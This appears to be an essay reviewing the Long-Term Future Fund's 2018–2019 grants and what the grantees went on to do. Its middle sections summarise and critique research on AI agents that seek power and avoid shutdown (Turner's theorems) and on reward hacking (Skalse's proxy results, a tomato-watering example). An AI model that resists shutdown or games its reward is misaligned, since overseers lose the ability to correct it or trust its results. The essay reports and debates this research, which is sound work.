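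The fund had just published a new report when she wrote this, and she expected somewhat more reports to follow. It also published the fictionalised applications of 2024, which showed applicants where its funding threshold lay without embarrassing anyone, although donors could not use them to check a real decision. EA Funds' *Grants Database* now lists 1,591 grants that its funds recommended between 2017 and 2025, and anyone can filter or download the list. The database is useful for counting grants but is a poor replacement for a manager's written account of their doubts. The Animal Welfare Fund, also part of EA Funds, still published a payout report for the second half of 2025, so regular reports were possible within the same organisation.

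### Why the long write-ups stopped

Most of the evidence suggests that openness declined because of a lack of time rather than harsh comments, although the readers who warned in 2019 that such comments would discourage openness could claim that the decline proved them right.

The comments do not seem to have frightened Habryka, who wrote at length again in August 2019. When a reader asked him afterwards which comments had been helpful and which had been emotionally draining, he said he was quite happy with how people had received the report and with the conversations that followed, but was too busy to say more. Every later explanation for a shorter report also mentions other work, the pandemic or the number of applications.

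The table shows the estimated hours a week, averaged over a year, that the fund would have needed to write reasons for every grant. The 2019 figure is based on the sum of that year's three rounds, and the others come from Bergal.

| Period | Grants | At one hour per write-up | At three hours per write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49 | 0.9 hours a week | 2.8 hours a week |
| 2020 | 34 | 0.7 hours a week | 2.0 hours a week |
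| March 2022 to March 2023 | 263 | 5.1 hours a week | 15.2 hours a week |

By 2022, even short write-ups would have taken up the five hours a week that the fund asked of a manager, which explains why Bergal gave up on them. The reports of November 2019 and April 2020 were shorter because one volunteer was able or willing to give less time, not because the fund was making more grants.

Criticism may have contributed to that. Habryka never fully explained why he had become less excited about the fund, and answering comments took hours he could have spent on the next report. The decision to make reports optional most closely matches the warnings, since it followed from people's fear of exposure. But the fears EA Funds described were about jobs and health, and people would have had them even if every comment in 2019 had been polite.

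In its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds promises a full-time team and fast grants. That team should have time to write a paragraph of reasons, a main doubt and a rough probability for each public grant, if it chooses to.

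## What became of the researchers and their work

The broadest public review of the grants' outcomes is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), by Nuño Sempere, who did it from outside the fund. He rated the grants recommended in November 2018 and April 2019. Their recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere worked mostly alone and briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, aiming for about 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

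Ozzie Gooen, who had received $90,000 for forecasting projects in those two rounds, suggested the exercise. Sempere skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He did not say which grants these were, though Gooen's two are obvious candidates. He rated the other 23 as follows.

| Rating | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
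| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| All | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

When a reader asked whose expectations he meant, Sempere said he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund managers had given for it, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. A workshop that went ahead as planned could therefore get the same rating as a useful new theory.

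He kept his notes on most of the individual grants private, because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his ratings were speculative. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, but outsiders cannot check most of the ratings or work out how the alignment grants did. Only five of the thirteen alignment grants were in these two rounds, and the other eight came later in 2019.

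### How many grants succeeded

The success rate depends mostly on what one assumes about the six grants with very little information.

| Assumption about the six unknown grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| All of them failed | 11 of 23, or 48% | 41% |
| They resembled the others | 11 of 17, or 65% | 63% |
| All of them succeeded | 17 of 23, or 74% | 76% |

Sempere wrote that part of him found "a 30 to 40% success rate" disappointing, but his table shows a rate of at least 48% by number of grants. He didn't explain the difference. He may have been thinking of the rate by money, which is at least 41%, or he may have divided the 11 successes by all 28 grants, which gives 39%.

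The 23 grants he rated and the five he skipped total $998,650, which is $20,000 less than the two rounds' published recommendations of $1,018,650. The number of grants matches only if he included the burnout project and the books, which private donors paid for. In that case no grant is missing, and the $20,000 difference has no obvious explanation. It is too small to affect the overall results.

The lowest figures are almost certainly too low, because they would be right only if a brief search had found every success. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few of the quiet grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. The 65% figure is probably too high, because people whose projects go well usually have more reason to post about them. The true rate seems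 most likely to be somewhere between the two, but six unanswered emails leave a lot of uncertainty in a sample of 23.

Readers disagreed about whether the result was good. One thought that so many successes suggested the fund was taking too few risks. Another concluded that the managers had been well calibrated, because the grants, excluding the unknown ones, split almost evenly between better than expected, as expected and worse than expected. Someone else observed that the table would look the same even if a single grant had done 99% of the good.

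Leaving out total value matters most when evaluating hits-based giving. If 11 of a fund's 23 grants succeed and each does $60,000 worth of good, the total is $660,000. A second fund with 22 failures and one success worth $3 million has a success rate of only 4% but does more than four times as much good. Sempere agreed that this omission was one of the weakest parts of his evaluation. A reader suggested adding a category for extreme successes and thought the note-taking company Roam Research might belong in it, but Roam's grants came after the two rounds Sempere evaluated.

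### Experience, and two ratings in public

Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. He thought this suggested a pattern in which people start work unpaid, show that they can do it, and later get funding. Gooen, who had read the private version, had the same impression, and distinguished people who had already done something valuable from those who merely seemed prestigious.

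This advice is useful for a fund, but it has weaknesses. Experienced people leave more traces online, so a search finds their successes more easily. Sempere also thought that research projects with a well-defined plan had done better, but admitted he might be calling the failed ones badly defined because they had failed. A fund that pays only people who have already worked for free will also miss anyone who can't afford to, which is presumably one of the trade-offs he had in mind.

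He said that grants to individuals had done better than grants to organisations, although there were few organisations, and that most individuals pursuing research had clearly done well. Conferences and workshops had generally taken place as promised. He counted only one grant for study, so his evaluation offers almost no evidence about the study grants that became more common later in 2019.

Sempere published his full notes on two grants, one of which was $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos on alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant. The nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000, or about 963,000 in total, so the grant comes to roughly 4 cents a view. Sempere calculated 7 cents because he assumed that Miles had received a grant each year. Miles also had about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters and presumably some advertising income, so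 the fund deserved only part of the credit, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected.

The average audience grew fivefold, which is good evidence that Miles could make videos people wanted to watch. Sempere accepted that the value depended mainly on whether the videos led anyone into research, brought in donors or changed opinion more widely, and nobody had measured that.

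The other was the $50,000 for Kocherga, the community café in Moscow. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept it running until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online and ran 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere rated it as successful as expected, but noted that the case for its wider impact had changed little in three years.

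Jonas Vollmer, who by then ran EA Funds, welcomed the evaluation and suggested paying $2,000 for any future review that forum readers scored highly enough, whatever it concluded. No comparable public evaluation of the August and November 2019 grants seems to exist, so the evidence on most of the alignment researchers has to come from their later work.

### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner has the best-documented record of the thirteen. In 2020 he extended his impact measure from tiny grid worlds to a larger, more chaotic game. The system had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns, and it wasn't told that the patterns mattered. It avoided them even though it was preserving its ability to pursue only one randomly chosen goal.

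His best-known work from this period is about what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Several writers had argued for this idea on the grounds that a machine can achieve little without resources and nothing once it is off. Sceptics replied that these writers were merely projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the argument with mathematics.

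They defined a state's power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect.

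Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so it gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, and its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either will pick the better one. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9.

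The main theorems rest on a swapping argument. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some other state the agent could stay in makes staying on the best choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with at least one that favours survival, and when there are many other states to stay in, most rearrangements of the rewards favour survival. For example, if an agent that maximises its long-run average reward can settle in any of ten states, one of them being off, and the rewards are random, being off is best only a tenth of the time.

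Turner and colleagues gave the example of Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but replacing the score with arbitrary rewards for different situations. For most such rewards, the best player avoids the ghosts, because dying leads to a single "game over" screen while surviving leaves thousands of possible endings open.

In the paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems cover only agents that choose perfectly and can see everything relevant in a world with a finite number of states, whereas trained systems are rarely perfect. They also acknowledged that the theorems concern most possible reward functions, but designers do not pick rewards at random. They conjectured that agents that choose perfectly would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they did not prove this, and they said that nobody yet formally understood when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

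*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner wrote with his PhD adviser Prasad Tadepalli, dropped the assumption that the decision-maker chooses perfectly. The same tendency appears in many ways of making decisions, as long as changing some input can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted both papers and made the first a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of submissions.

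### How well the theorems have held up

Nobody seems to dispute the proofs, but people disagree about what they imply for real AI systems. The most thorough recent criticism is *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026). He argues that anyone who fears a catastrophe needs to show that many AI agents would probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than the theorems support. He points out that money helps people achieve most of their goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

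His first objection is that avoiding shutdown is different from seizing control. An agent that already wanted to take over would have a reason to resist being switched off, but this doesn't explain why it would want to take over. Power in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want more of it to help people or save the whales.

The second objection uses Thorstad's Dreamland thought experiment, which replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, so the theorems imply that entering it is the best choice under most reward functions. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to fix. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the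 same. That is surely right, but it means that counting states was never a reliable way to predict what agents would want.

Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent itself. He imagines an agent that values being off at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. It will switch itself off because it acts on the values it has, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead.

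The theorems are a real warning if designers have little control over what a system ends up wanting, because most of the possible goals are bad. They hardly matter in practice if training reliably steers systems towards a small, well-behaved set of goals. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that designers usually try to specify good rewards but may find it hard to avoid ones that encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't show how hard this is, because that depends on how training works in practice.

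Even so, a critic in 2026 chose this paper, the work of a PhD student on a small grant, as the leading formal argument for instrumental convergence and noted that most later theorems on the subject built on its model.

### Turner's own verdict

Turner became one of the harshest critics of the work. In September 2021 he told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that his impact measure did not deal with inner alignment, the problem of making sure a trained system has the goal its designers trained it for. He also doubted that maximizing an objective was the right way to think about the kind of AI people should build.

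After finishing his PhD, Turner went further, calling the method "pointless for AGI alignment" in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), though he still thought the results were cool. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He had continued partly because the work was comfortable, with clear boundaries and the satisfaction of proving another theorem. In 2019 a friend suggested that he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem, but he told himself he needed to read more first.

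Turner came round to roughly the technical opinion Habryka had held when recommending the grant. He also criticised a habit Habryka had admired. Turner had worked through so much mathematics partly because he felt he owed a debt until he knew as much as better-known thinkers, and he now thought this had distracted him. He was still proud of having learned it, and he never regretted starting on real problems before finishing the textbooks, which Habryka had also praised.

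A commenter who, like Turner, had stopped working on impact measures thought Turner was being too hard on his power-seeking theorems. The commenter had often shown the paper to researchers at DeepMind, because a formal paper at a major conference persuaded them more easily than earlier informal essays had. Turner replied by asking whether anyone could imagine saying one day that alignment would not have been solved without his theorems. The commenter could imagine it, if somebody used them to build systems with no incentive to seek power.

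By October 2024, Turner worried that the first paper was misleading people, and he sometimes fantasized about retracting it. The paper treats reward as what an agent wants. He had come to think that reward shapes a system's habits during training but doesn't necessarily make the system want reward, much as a dog trained with biscuits may end up liking walks. He thought the 2022 paper was more likely to apply to real systems.

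He had also expected advanced AI to come from robots learning by trial and error. Once AI systems learned from human language, they could be expected to know that nobody wants a vase smashed to get a room cleaned faster, and worrying about it seemed quaint. He could still imagine using his method to make an AI agent check with its user before doing anything drastic, though perhaps simply asking it to check would be enough. His verdict may prove too harsh, since *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* took up the method in 2026.

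### What Turner did next

Turner's idea that other researchers have used most came in 2023, four years after the grant. As it processes text, a language model produces long lists of numbers that carry information about meaning and tone. Turner and the people he was mentoring recorded the lists for the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" list from the "Love" list. They then added the difference, which they called a steering vector, to the model's numbers while it was writing. This made the model's text more positive without retraining.

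Turner had first tried this on a small system that moved a mouse through a maze towards some cheese. Subtracting a "cheese" vector made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. After seeing it work in only a few mazes, he estimated a 60% chance that the technique would be important for language models. Dozens of papers followed, but the technique doesn't work for everything. At Google DeepMind, Turner and a colleague failed to use it to raise the Gemini model's scores on standard tests.

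Alex Turner's page at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, describes steering vectors as a "now-staple" technique. MATS has an interest in praising its mentors' work, but the number of follow-up papers supports the description. Turner's mentoring there, which began in early 2023, is also the kind of indirect benefit Habryka hoped for when he wrote that he wanted others to follow Turner's example.

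After his PhD, Turner was a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research group at Berkeley, and then joined Google DeepMind. According to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), he resigned in 2026 after Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes months of lobbying colleagues and executives, including a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight that Google did not adopt. He had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote it.

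Habryka described the grant as a bet on Turner, and by that standard it looks very good. Turner himself thinks it failed as a bet on impact measures. Both descriptions of the grant are fair, but a bet on a person is much less likely to look like a failure, because a talented person will probably do something worthwhile over seven years and the funder can count any such work as a success.

### Four other researchers

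Four more of the thirteen have published enough for an outsider to follow their work. Each moved some distance from the plan they gave the fund, or built on it in ways the short write-ups did not describe.

Joar Skalse, who had asked for $10,000 to improve his machine learning skills, went on to study reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Thorstad mentions a system that was supposed to water tomatoes and lost points for every dry one it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. In 2022 Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger asked when a stand-in for the true goal is safe to maximize, meaning that doing better on the stand-in can never make things worse by the true measure. They proved that if the system can mix its behaviours freely, a stand-in is almost never safe. It has to rank every way of behaving exactly as the true goal does, unless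 one of the two gives them all the same score.

Each measure defines a direction in which behaviour improves. If the two directions differ at all, some change will improve behaviour by one measure and worsen it by the other. Designers therefore cannot make a stand-in measure safe just by making it nearly right, and have to limit how hard or how freely the system can pursue it.

Thorstad is less worried about such failures in advanced systems, because language models understand moral instructions well. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours for research, it refused. But a model's answer is weak evidence of how it would act after training had rewarded it for something slightly wrong. The theorem is about what a stand-in rewards, so it holds however well the system understands its designers.

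John Wentworth kept working on abstraction. His central hypothesis is that very different minds studying the same world will tend to arrive at the same concepts, because only a little information about any object affects things far away from it. He and David Lorell later stated conditions under which this must happen. Suppose you flip a bent coin 1,000 times. Once you know how bent it is, the first 500 flips don't help you predict the last 500. You can also estimate the bend quite well from either half. They proved that if one model of the world contains a quantity like the bend, which can be estimated from separate parts of the data, then any other model that explains how those parts are related must contain the same information.

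If real AI systems satisfy these conditions, people could hope to find human concepts inside them and give instructions in those terms. The proof can't establish whether they do, so this has to be tested by experiment. The conditions may well hold for simple physical objects but not for something like human welfare.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had a grant to study self-reference but later turned to the internal structure of neural networks. He helped found Timaeus, an organisation that studies how this structure develops during training. In a 2024 experiment, he, Shai, Marzen and others trained small language models on text from a process with hidden states. They found that the models' internal activations represented the probability of each hidden state, which is more information than the models needed to predict the next symbol.

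Vojtěch Kovařík used his grant to move from game theory into AI safety, and later combined the two. With Oesterheld and Conitzer, he analysed games in which one player can pay to simulate the other, as a company might run a copy of an AI agent before trusting it. Simulation can make both players better off if a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but in some other games it leaves both worse off.

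The other eight grantees are private individuals or have less public information about their work, and some may have done valuable work privately or under an employer's name. Sempere's experience with the 2018 and 2019 grantees who had little public record is a good reason not to guess what these eight accomplished.

### What the grants can take credit for

The fund gave $326,000 to thirteen people, five of whom went on to have visible research careers. The grants may not have caused this. If each of the thirteen had a 40% chance of such a career without the fund's help, about five would have succeeded anyway, and the same papers would exist.

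That 40% is a guess, but the five were clearly not unknown when they applied. Skalse's paper, Turner's work with DeepMind and the internships of Gietelink Oldenziel and Kovařík had counted in their favour, and Wentworth had attended a MIRI summer programme where researchers liked his proposals. The same background would have helped them find another funder or a job.

Turner's case is the clearest. He would almost certainly have continued without the fund, since he already had a paid PhD place. In his retrospective, he remembered deciding in 2018 that he would rather be expelled than miss an internship at CHAI, and finding an adviser who would let him work on AI safety, "funding be damned". Turner and colleagues also thanked BERI and CHAI for supporting him, so the fund shares the credit for the power-seeking paper with at least two others. Its grant probably sped up the work by freeing him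 from some teaching. That could be worth $30,000, but it doesn't make the fund responsible for everything he has done since.

The cost of each additional success depends on how likely the researcher was to succeed without the grant. Suppose a $30,000 grant gives someone a 50% chance of doing important research. If the fund counts every success as its own, each one costs $60,000. If the same person had a 40% chance without the grant, the fund added only 10 percentage points, and each additional success costs $300,000. If the chance without the grant was 10%, that cost falls to $75,000. A fund that picks the most promising applicants may therefore add the least, even though its alumni will be the most impressive.

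The little-known grantees are more important than they look. Someone with no university affiliation, no famous paper and no other offers is less likely to succeed, but if they do, the grant may be the reason. Turner and Skalse stand out in 2026 because they became well known, and choosing cases by later fame is the wrong way to find out what the grants did.

Comparing grantees with rejected applicants would help show what difference the grants made. This would be more informative than comparing the fund with other grantmakers, which a reader of Sempere's evaluation asked about, because the applicants all wanted the same kind of support at the same time. The ideal comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed out. The managers scored every application in April 2019, and applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff were presumably about equally promising, so a difference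 in what they did later would be largely due to the money.

Some promising applicants in the November 2018 round missed out only because the managers ran short of time. They make an even better comparison group, since that reason has little to do with how good they were. EA Funds reported that the managers might ask some of them to apply again, so anyone making the comparison would have to check who received money later.

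The main difficulty in comparing grantees with near misses is the small number of people. If 50% of grantees and 30% of near misses succeeded, the difference could easily be luck with only ten people in each group. A study would need about 93 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large, and the fund made only 54 grants in its four rounds of 2018 and 2019. By 2022 it was making more than 250 grants a year, so it could have run such a study then. It could also have chosen by lottery among applicants it judged equally good, which would have removed most doubts about whether the two groups were alike.

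Whoever rated the results would also have to contact people directly, because a public search would miss those who did good work without publicizing it. The rater should not know who had received a grant. Rejected applicants have little reason to help, although a small payment might persuade them.

There is one well-documented case from April 2019 of what a rejected applicant did next. Jeffrey Ladish carried out a shorter version of his study of civilisational collapse without the grant, which might have paid for a longer and better one.
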